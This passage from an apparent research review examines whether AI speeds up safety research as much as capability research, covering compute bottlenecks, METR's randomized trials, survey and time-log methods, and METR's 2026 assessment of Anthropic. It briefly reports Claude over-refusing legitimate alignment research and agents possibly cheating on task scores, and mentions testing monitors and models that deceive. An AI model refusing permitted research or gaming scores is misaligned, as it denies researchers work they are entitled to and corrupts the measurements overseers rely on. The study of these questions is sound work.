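The argument does not cover all safety research. A team that wants to stop a chatbot from flattering its users can release a new version and check whether it flatters them less, at little risk. Even for questions that are unsafe to test, the argument implies a difference in speedup only if poor feedback hinders AI more than it hinders people. One reader replied to Griffin that people also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal. If poor feedback slows people and AI equally, safety research will be slower than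 capability research but will gain as much from AI.

Bowkis and colleagues give some reasons to think that AI would make more errors than people in safety research. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and some AI errors may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten papers by AI agents may provide much less evidence than ten independent papers. These are good reasons to check AI-written safety research carefully, but they don't establish how often people would err on the same questions.

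Shah gives a different reply in *rohinmshah's shortform*. At some point, a safety method tested only on systems that can't take over must work on systems that can, but he thinks the gap between those systems is much smaller than the one between current models and superintelligence. If models improve gradually, researchers can test each method on a system only slightly weaker than the next. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident. Researchers can often catch misbehaviour in current models because the models write down their intentions or deceive clumsily, and methods that work on them may fail on systems beyond human level.

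Researchers may also find better substitutes. Carlsmith argues that automated empirical researchers could greatly help automate the rest of alignment research, including conceptual work. *Takes on automating alignment* recommends turning more alignment problems into tasks with a score. For instance, an agent could improve a method for filtering training data by maximising the reduction in misalignment per piece of data removed. The post warns that agents may cheat on such scores, and suggests keeping the final test data where the agent can't reach it. Even then, someone would still have to judge whether the score measured the right thing.

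### Limits on computing power

AI can supply more research labour, but experiments also need chips. If capability researchers already have more ideas than they can afford to test, extra labour won't help them much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this argument with a standard economic formula:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is labour, K is computing power and α is roughly the share of tasks that labour performs. ρ measures how well labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is below 0, extra labour eventually stops helping. In Forethought's example, ρ = −0.2, α = 0.5 and K is fixed at 1. Ten times as much labour multiplies output by 2.8, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 6, and no amount of labour can multiply it by more than 32.

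Suppose safety research follows the same formula but labour performs 90% of its tasks. Ten times as much labour would multiply its output by about 7.5. Safety research would gain 2.7 times as much as capability research, even though AI supplied the same increase in labour to both.

Economists have not settled the value of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that researchers with too few chips can design and choose their experiments more carefully. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and whether they found evidence of a bottleneck depended on how they counted experiments. Labour could readily replace computing power in the model that used computing power itself, but not in the model that adjusted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems.

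A shortage of computing power can slow capability progress even if it doesn't set a strict ceiling. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also require experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace. Safety work that needs few chips could speed up a lot in that scenario, though Anthropic is very unsure whether anyone could solve alignment there.

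Safety research can run short of chips too, since companies decide how many it gets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between developers, assumes as a starting point that capability research receives 50% of a company's computing power and safety research 5%. With shares like these, a safety team could wait as long to run experiments that need little computing power as a capability team waits to run ones that need a lot. Some safety work is also becoming more expensive, and Africa reports that one group was spending millions more on computing power for it.

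### Shared skills and a revised estimate

Much empirical safety work is ordinary engineering. Africa's examples include running a set of tests on a new model and training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Both fit Cotton-Barratt's point about overlapping skills. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all such well-specified work within 6 to 12 months. Leaving scheming aside, Carlsmith likewise thinks alignment research should be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work, unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. He believes the difficulty of evaluating alignment research is such a reason.

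Africa thought AI would help much less with turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it. He expected about a twofold speedup on this step, with no sudden jump within 18 months. He believed most of his team's research was stuck there.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes how Braun, an interpretability researcher, changed his estimate. He once thought a tenfold speedup in safety research would require dangerously capable AI. He changed his mind while working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network into simpler parts. His team spent most of its time training tiny networks under many settings, studying the results and starting again. Braun thought a fleet of agents could run much of this cycle. He expected that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models,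 would make the work 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier.

Two months later Braun lowered this to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from tiny networks to real models, so training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. He still thought he had underestimated the speedup of safety research, though by less than he had said. Both figures are one person's forecasts, and another researcher doubted that the routine parts were easy to hand over. But because the research programme stayed the same, the revision suggests that slow experiments and unclear feedback can reduce how much AI helps, creating differences within safety research as well as between safety and capability research.

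Running many agents at once could offset some of this. *Takes on automating alignment* credits the success of Anthropic's automated safety researchers partly to the number of experiments they ran, and suggests that people who ran as many experiments might have done better. Parallel work suits tasks where many mediocre results are useful, such as generating attacks to test a monitor. It is less useful when people have to study every result.

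Safety researchers may also get less help from the same AI. Africa reports that colleagues at the AI Security Institute found that Claude too readily refused to help with alignment research. Researchers outside the leading companies may have to wait for models that capability teams already use internally. Wehner suggests giving safety researchers a new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities.

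### Data that could test each explanation

Several of these causes occur together. Conceptual safety work, for example, has unclear feedback, involves little engineering and needs little computing power. Comparing the average speedup in each field therefore can't show how much each cause contributes. Researchers would need to compare tasks that differ in only one respect, or change one condition, such as the number of chips, and measure the effect. For questions that nobody can safely test, the best available evidence is indirect.

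| Hypothesis | Data that would support it | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer feedback gives capability research a larger speedup | In both fields, AI speeds up tasks with quick, clear results more than other tasks, and the gap between fields shrinks when feedback is equally clear | Safety tasks still gain less when feedback is equally clear, or clarity makes no difference |
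| Capability research gains more because it contains more engineering | Capability researchers spend a larger share of their time on engineering, and AI speeds up engineering more than judgement | The shares are similar, or AI speeds up engineering less in safety research |
| Differences in task length cause a difference in speedup | Speedup falls as tasks get longer, and one field has longer tasks | Task lengths are similar in both fields, or length does not affect speedup |
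| A shortage of computing power holds back capability research more | With chips held fixed, extra AI labour speeds up safety projects more; extra chips help capability projects more | Capability projects gain just as much from extra labour, or safety projects wait as long for chips |
| One field gains more from parallel work | Adding agents raises the rate of sound results more in that field | The gains are equal, or extra checking cancels them out |
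| Safety research has more easy ideas left to try | AI-assisted safety work yields many sound results at first, then declines faster than capability work for the same effort | Results per unit of effort hold steady, or decline at the same rate in both fields |
| Safety researchers have worse access to AI | Their speedup rises towards that of capability researchers when they get the same models and fewer refusals | The gap stays the same when access is equal |
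| AI helps less with questions that are unsafe to test | On similar questions with answers hidden from the participants, AI users make more errors than people without AI, and capability tasks show no such increase | AI users are at least as accurate, and findings on weaker models keep holding for stronger ones |

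## What can randomized trials show?

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign which work gets AI, so a trial can show AI's effect more reliably than a survey or a work log can. Trials have so far covered software engineering and a few research tasks. As of early December 2026, nobody has published one that compares safety research with capability research.

### How a trial works

Most trials of AI assistance on people's own work follow roughly these steps:

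1. **Collect real tasks.** Each participant lists work they already plan to do, such as finding out why a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage, and describes what would count as finishing it. They do this before anyone knows which tasks will get AI, because people might otherwise plan bigger tasks when they know they will have help.
2. **Forecast their length.** The participant estimates how long each task would take with AI and without it. The second estimate serves as a measure of difficulty.
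3. **Assign each task at random.** The equivalent of a coin flip decides whether the participant may use AI on the task.
4. **Record the time.** The participant logs all the hours the task takes, including prompting, checking and later corrections. Screen recordings can confirm the log and reveal forbidden use of AI.
5. **Score the output.** Someone who doesn't know which results involved AI checks them against the agreed description. Without this step, rushed work would look like a speedup.

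The researchers then compare the logarithms of the times, because a speedup is a ratio. On a log scale, going from two hours to one counts the same as going from twenty hours to ten. If AI lowers the average log time by 0.69, the speedup is exp(0.69), or about 2.

### Randomizing tasks, people or weeks

When researchers randomize by task, each participant works both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow people largely cancel out. But participants can keep tasks out of the study if they don't want to do them without AI. AI's help on one task can also carry over to a task meant to be done without it, for example when someone reuses code that an agent wrote the day before.

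Randomizing by person means that each participant uses AI for all of their tasks or for none. This prevents AI help on one task from affecting the same person's no-AI tasks, and it lets people with AI organize their day around it. But some people must give up AI entirely, and differences between people no longer cancel out. Suppose 20 people do 122 tasks in total, and log time has a standard deviation of 0.8 between one person's tasks and 0.5 between people's averages. Randomizing by task would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup, while randomizing by person would have about a one in three chance.

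A third option is to randomize by week, so that each person is assigned at random to work with or without AI that week. Participants can then run several agents at once during an AI week, and the researchers can count the whole week's output instead of timing overlapping tasks. However, the researchers must decide how much each piece of output is worth. Participants may also save the work AI does best for the weeks when they have it, which would exaggerate the speedup.

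*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how AI's effects spread between participants. In a research group whose members share code and results every day, people assigned to work without AI will benefit from their colleagues' use of it. The people running the trial might then have to randomize whole teams, and few organizations have enough safety teams for that.

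### The 2025 trial of open-source developers

Early trials gave everyone the same small task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, some with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. METR instead studied experienced developers doing their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

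The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. They could use any AI tools on 136 of the tasks and none on the other 110. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a speedup factor of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts showed that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

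Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1.25. Experts in economics and machine learning who saw a description of the study predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers could not judge whether AI was making them faster, but they could judge which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

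The developers felt a speedup about 1.5 times the one Becker and colleagues measured. If safety and capability researchers both overestimated their speedups by that factor, the error would cancel out in the ratio of safety speedup to capability speedup. If only capability researchers did, the ratio would appear to be 0.67 instead of 1 when both fields had gained equally.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and said that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. A safety researcher writing a small new program might therefore have gained from the same tools.

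Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't prompt it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if people sometimes choose not to.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools tested are far behind current ones. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, since many later estimates of how much AI helps researchers rely on self-reports.

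### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The speedups in the last column are calculated from the changes in time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup |
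|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks it helped most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

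METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Withholding tasks from a trial can lower the measured speedup substantially. Suppose a capability researcher has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI makes five of them four times as fast but doesn't affect the rest. With AI, the work takes 62.5 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.6. If the researcher withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 52.5 hours instead of 60, and the measured speedup is 1.14.

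When a trial compares two fields, withholding tasks can hide the difference between them. Suppose a safety researcher also has ten tasks of ten hours, but AI speeds up only two of them. The true speedup is 1.18 and the relative speedup is 0.74. If both researchers withheld every task that AI speeds up, the trial would show a speedup of 1 in each field, and so a relative speedup of 1. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after people have decided which tasks to submit.

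It is uncertain how much selection changed METR's result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, started from an overall speedup of 6% and adjusted it for missing tasks and developers. With assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, the adjusted speedup was 20%. The analyst offered this figure as a test of how much selection could matter, not as a best guess. It is well below the speedups some of the developers reported for themselves, but it depends on guesses about tasks that nobody timed.

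METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this kind of trial "now unreliable". METR planned shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It also considered giving everyone the same task, or randomizing by developer. It expected that randomizing by developer would lead developers to withhold fewer tasks but would make recruitment harder and effects harder to detect. It also planned to rely more on surveys, records of AI use and tests of AI working alone. When it assessed Anthropic later in 2026, it used company data, surveys and interviews, as Lorica describes, and ran no trial.

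### Trials on research tasks

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that came closer to research. It tested whether AI helps people reproduce published results, which means getting a paper's code to run and checking its output against a figure in the paper. Both safety and capability researchers do this. Five of the paper's coauthors, all with master's degrees in data science, worked on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted five papers with a coding agent and five by hand, for a total of 50 attempts.

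Manual attempts took 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. The true difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The 2.11 figure compares whole session lengths, so the saving in human labour could be much greater if people did other work while the agent ran.

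Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so they measured speed but not correctness. Their sample was also too small to show whether AI helped more in one field than another.

In November 2026, METR ran a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). METR randomly assigned them to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

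Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which may make it easier to recruit people. But 1.8 is the gain from replacing one model with another, not the gain from having AI at all. The task is also clearly capability research and has a score that anyone can read, so the result provides little evidence about safety research.

METR has tested AI on work closer to safety research, but without human partners. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI could still speed up a person who designs evaluations, by writing the code or finding faults in a draft, but only a trial with people could measure that.

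### A trial of both fields

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues suggested comparing how people alone, AI alone, and people using AI perform on AI research tasks. They noted that such trials would be expensive because they require skilled participants.

A first trial could randomize by task. Researchers from both fields would list all the work they planned for the next few weeks, forecast how long each task would take and agree on a standard for each result. Someone outside the trial would label each task as safety or capability before the assignment. Each researcher would then have access to AI for a random half of the tasks on their list. The organisers would record any tasks that people withheld, along with the forecasts for them, to see whether one field was withholding more of the tasks it expected AI to speed up.

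*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much AI helps people cause harm, and recommends also running AI alone on the same tasks. This would be useful here too. If an agent can finish most of the capability tasks by itself but few of the safety tasks, that would help explain why the speedups differ.

The analysis could use this equation:

log(time) = person effect + a·AI + b·safety + d·(AI × safety)

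"AI" is 1 if the participant could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and "safety" is 1 for a safety task and 0 for a capability task. The person effect accounts for some people being faster than others. A fuller version would add terms for each task's forecast length and random variation.

- For a capability task, AI changes log time by a, so the speedup is exp(−a).
- For a safety task, AI changes log time by a + d, so the speedup is exp(−a − d).
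- Dividing the second speedup by the first leaves exp(−d), which is the relative speedup.

The coefficient b captures how much longer safety tasks take than capability tasks without AI, and it has no effect on the relative speedup.

The two invented 100-hour projects had speedups of 2.56 for capability and 1.72 for safety. These correspond to a = −0.94 and a + d = −0.54, so d is 0.40 and the relative speedup is exp(−0.40), or 0.67. A positive d means AI speeds up safety research less than capability research.

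Becker and colleagues compared groups of developers, such as those with and without experience of Cursor, using an equation of the same form but with forecasts instead of person effects. They warned that their trial was too small to support firm conclusions about such differences.

The equation describes typical times, but a few tasks that take extremely long can shift the average. Suppose AI makes safety tasks less predictable, raising the standard deviation of their log times from 0.8 to 1.0, but leaves other tasks as predictable as before. If log times follow a bell curve, the average safety task with AI then takes about 20% longer than the equation implies. A manager planning a year's work would need to know this, so the organisers should report average hours as well as exp(−d).

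### How many tasks would it need?

The number of tasks a trial needs depends on the smallest difference it must detect. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference between the two speedups, which is about the difference between the invented projects, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Suppose also that log time has a standard deviation of 0.8 after allowing for differences between people, so tasks commonly take a little over twice or a little under half the typical time.

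First consider an easier question: whether AI speeds up work at all in a single pooled group. With N tasks divided equally, each half has N/2 tasks, so its average log time has variance 2σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation. The difference between the two averages has variance 4σ²/N. To detect a ratio r with 80% power, the trial needs:

N = 4σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 0.8 and r = 1.5, N is about 122.

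To compare the fields, the trial needs four groups: safety with AI, safety without AI, capability with AI, and capability without AI. Each group has N/4 tasks, so each average has variance 4σ²/N. The estimate of d combines all four averages, and their variances add up to 16σ²/N. That is four times the variance of the pooled estimate, so the trial needs four times as many tasks, or about 490.

| Difference between the two speedups | Tasks needed if σ = 0.8 | Tasks needed if σ = 0.6 |
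|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 167 | 94 |
| 1.5-fold | 489 | 275 |
| 1.25-fold | 1,614 | 908 |

Good forecasts can make the trial much smaller. The confidence interval in METR's 2025 trial implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 after adjusting for the developers' forecasts. With that standard deviation, 275 tasks would be enough. Researchers may forecast less accurately than developers, though, especially when they don't know whether an experiment will work.

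The calculation assumes that the four groups are the same size and that tasks are independent once the person effect has accounted for differences in speed between people. The second assumption fails if AI helps some people more than others. Suppose 20 people take part, ten from each field, and the effect of AI on log time varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 490 tasks, the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference falls from 80% to about 42%. Even unlimited tasks would raise it to only about 62%, because ten people are too few to represent a field. A trial would need about 60 people doing 980 tasks to bring the chance back to 80%.

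*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of tasks needed from 490 to about 830. A trial that finds no significant difference also doesn't show that AI speeds up both fields equally. With 490 tasks, an estimated relative speedup of exactly 1 would still have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 1.33.

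METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, so a trial with 490 short tasks is realistic. If each task took two hours and participants earned $150 an hour, their pay would total $147,000. If each task took a 40-hour week, the trial would need almost ten person-years of work, and pay would total $2.9 million.

### What could still go wrong?

This cost pushes organisers towards short tasks, which may not represent research. In 2025, METR asked developers to keep tasks under two hours or split them up, and some said the tasks were smaller than their usual work. Splitting a safety project this way could remove the parts where AI helps least. For example, a two-hour task might be to plot how often a model lies under each of ten conditions. Deciding whether those conditions reveal anything about deception could take weeks of thought between tasks, which the trial would not time.

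A time limit can also distort the result by hiding how long unfinished tasks would have taken. If a safety task would take eight hours by hand and two with AI, the true speedup is 4, but a trial that stops at three hours and counts the manual attempt as three hours will measure 1.5. If safety tasks reach the limit more often than capability tasks, the trial will underestimate the relative speedup of safety research. Statistical methods for unfinished tasks can reduce this error, but not if the limit cuts off most of the manual attempts.

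Recruiting people to work without AI will probably get harder as AI improves. Higher pay and shorter trials would help. If they aren't enough, the organisers could randomize between an older and a newer model in both fields, as METR did in one field. Then exp(−d) would show whether the newer model helped safety research as much as it helped capability research. It wouldn't measure the relative speedup compared with no AI, but repeating the trial with each new model would show whether safety was falling further behind.

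The models may also change during the trial. According to Newsroom America, METR's original time-horizon tests showed that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, task length would nearly triple during a six-month trial. If most of the safety tasks came in the first half and most of the capability tasks in the second, the better models could make AI appear to speed up capability research more, even if any given model helped both fields equally.

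Running the trials in both fields at the same time prevents this, and keeping everyone on one version of one model makes the result easier to interpret. The model would still be old by the time the result was published. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how much more AI helps people as its test scores rise, then using each new model's scores to predict how much it will help. That would work for safety research only if the tests measured the skills it needs.

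Differences in skill with AI tools are harder to deal with. In METR's 2025 trial, the only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the apparent gain to about zero. If capability researchers have had more practice with coding agents than safety researchers, d will partly measure that practice. Giving everyone a few hours of training beforehand would help, but it can't replace months of daily use.

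Most researchers also can't switch fields for a trial. A specialist in training efficiency who was assigned to write a safety case wouldn't be expected to produce a typical result. If each person works in only one field, the person effect absorbs b, though the trial can still estimate d by comparing how much AI helps each group. But d then reflects differences between the people as well as between the tasks. This may not matter for measuring how much each field currently gains, since the people are part of the field, but testing whether safety work is inherently harder to speed up requires separating the effect of the tasks from that of the people.

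Recruiting some people who do both kinds of work would help, because the organisers could directly compare how much AI speeds up each person's safety and capability tasks. They could also give both groups a few identical tasks that are equally familiar to each, such as reproducing a published result. Suppose AI made capability researchers twice as fast on these tasks and safety researchers 1.6 times as fast, a ratio of 0.8. If the same ratio for the groups' own work was 0.67, the part due to the work itself would be about 0.67 / 0.8, or 0.84, provided that the groups' difference in skill mattered equally on both sets of tasks.

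## What do surveys, time logs and company records show?

Without running a trial, a company can learn something about how much AI helps by surveying its researchers, logging their hours, or looking up how many people and chips each team has. These methods cover real projects, including ones that last months, and nobody has to give up AI. But they have no control group, so someone has to remember or estimate how the work would have gone without AI.

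### Asking staff

Chan and colleagues propose surveys in which researchers estimate, for each kind of task, how much faster AI makes them and how many hours a week it saves. The tasks include writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. The company can then compare teams, for example its interpretability team with its pre-training team. Asking about each task helps explain any difference between them. If both teams report the same gain on coding but the interpretability team reports a smaller gain overall, the likely reason is that it does less coding.

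A person's team only roughly indicates whether they do safety or capability research, because people on safety teams also build general tools and people on training teams also work on safety. It would be more accurate to ask each person about the last project they finished and have someone else label it as safety or capability research.

METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a new tool at first and underrate it once they are used to it. People may also forget about work that AI has taken over completely. Suppose a safety researcher used to spend ten hours a week labelling transcripts, and an agent now does it all. A year later, she may no longer think of labelling as part of her job and may leave those ten hours out of her estimate of the time AI saves her. If AI takes over whole tasks more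 often in capability research than in safety research, surveys will understate its help more in capability research, and so overstate how much safety research gains by comparison.

Small samples also make the comparison imprecise. Suppose 30 safety researchers and 60 capability researchers answer a survey, and the logarithms of their speedup estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. If safety researchers report two thirds of the speedup that capability researchers do, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.49 to 0.91. With eight people in one group and ten in the other, it runs from about 0.35 to 1.28, so the survey couldn't show which field gained more.

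Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, recommended changing all three, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the survey as non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised, so outsiders could not check it.

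METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can automate research fully. Surveys can also miss such a speedup if they ask only about full automation. For the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked staff whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Safety and capability researchers could all truthfully answer "no" even if AI had tripled the pace of one field and left the other's unchanged.

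Asking for a number is better, but respondents need to know what the number measures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one strict reading of that answer, a serial uplift of four across all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. If capability researchers answer "four" because they write four times as much code, while safety researchers use the stricter meaning, their answers aren't comparable.

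Reported speedups were higher still by October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The average also covers staff in general, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers gained less than their colleagues.

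### Logging hours

A time log relies less on memory. The logging software that Chan and colleagues propose could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. They would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity across all researchers, which would merge the two fields. A log designed to compare them could work like this:

1. Pick work that each field repeats, such as testing a new model for sabotage or tuning a training program, and agree on what counts as finished.
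2. Have someone outside the team label each project as safety, capability or mixed before it starts.
3. Let the software assign every 15 minutes to a project and an activity. Researchers correct the entries each evening and add any work they did away from the screen.
4. Record how long agents run separately from how long people work.
5. If someone later has to repair a finished result, add those hours to the original project.
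6. Ask an independent researcher to recheck a random sample of results and record the errors.

Checking needs its own category. The table shows invented logs for one safety evaluation and one capability project, in hours of human work.

| Activity | Safety, without AI | Safety, with AI | Capability, without AI | Capability, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
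| Writing and debugging code | 40 | 5 | 48 | 6 |
| Running experiments | 12 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Interpreting results | 20 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Directing AI | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Checking code and results, including AI output | 8 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 64 | 96 | 40 |

The safety evaluation takes a third less time with AI, although checking takes three times as long. The total times give a speedup of 1.5 for safety and 2.4 for capability, a relative speedup of 0.63, but the totals alone don't show why the two differ. Checking accounts for much of the gap. If it had stayed at eight hours, the safety project would have taken 48 hours and the relative speedup would have been 0.83.

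Suppose the safety team then falls behind schedule and cuts its checking from 24 hours back to eight. Its total drops to 48 hours and its speedup rises from 1.5 to 2, so a log of totals would make it look as though AI had become more helpful. A log with categories would show the cut in checking, and the rechecked sample would help show whether more errors were getting through.

Percentages can also mislead, because a task's share of time rises when other work shrinks. In the example, checking rises from 8% to 38% of the safety team's time, but it would have risen to 17% even if the team had spent the same eight hours on it. Companies should record hours per finished piece of work as well as shares of the week.

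Checking is likely to increase. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This is hard to classify at an AI company, because a tool for watching agents might be part of the work of using AI on a capability project or a piece of safety research in its own right. Counting it as safety research will make capability research appear to take less work and safety research appear more productive.

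The columns for work without AI are the hardest to fill in. A company that starts logging now can measure only later changes, unless old calendars and code records show how long the same work used to take. Priorities may shift between logs, and researchers at different levels or on different problems are hard to compare. Some researchers may also object to being monitored. Chan and colleagues rate the method as moderately feasible and expect it to get easier as AI takes over the tracking.

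### Counting people and chips

Personnel departments already track each team's size and seniority. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting these figures by team, along with rough signs of performance such as goals met, salaries or computing budgets. If a safety team lost half its members and still delivered the same evaluations at the same standard, AI would be a plausible explanation.

Headcount shows much less without a record of output. Teams shrink because of budgets and strategy as well as automation, and they can also grow because of AI. Until AI can do a whole job, it may make the people who do the rest more valuable, so the team that gains most might also hire most. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as agents worked more hours. This fits the idea that agents are doing junior work, but it doesn't show whether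 either field is getting results faster.

Headcount still helps separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff. If a company doubles its capability team and keeps its safety team the same size, capability research will probably speed up more than safety research, even if AI helps every researcher equally.

Records of computing power can show how much each team has for its experiments and how much it uses to run agents. Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that they help, but a safety team without enough computing power to run them will have trouble getting the same speedup as a capability team that has enough. The main difficulty is classifying work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose 6% of a company's research computing goes purely to safety, 84% purely to capability, and 10% to work that serves both. Safety's share is either 6% or 16%, depending on how the company classifies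 the shared work, so the company should publish both figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes training metrics, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

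METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of what follows.

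| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

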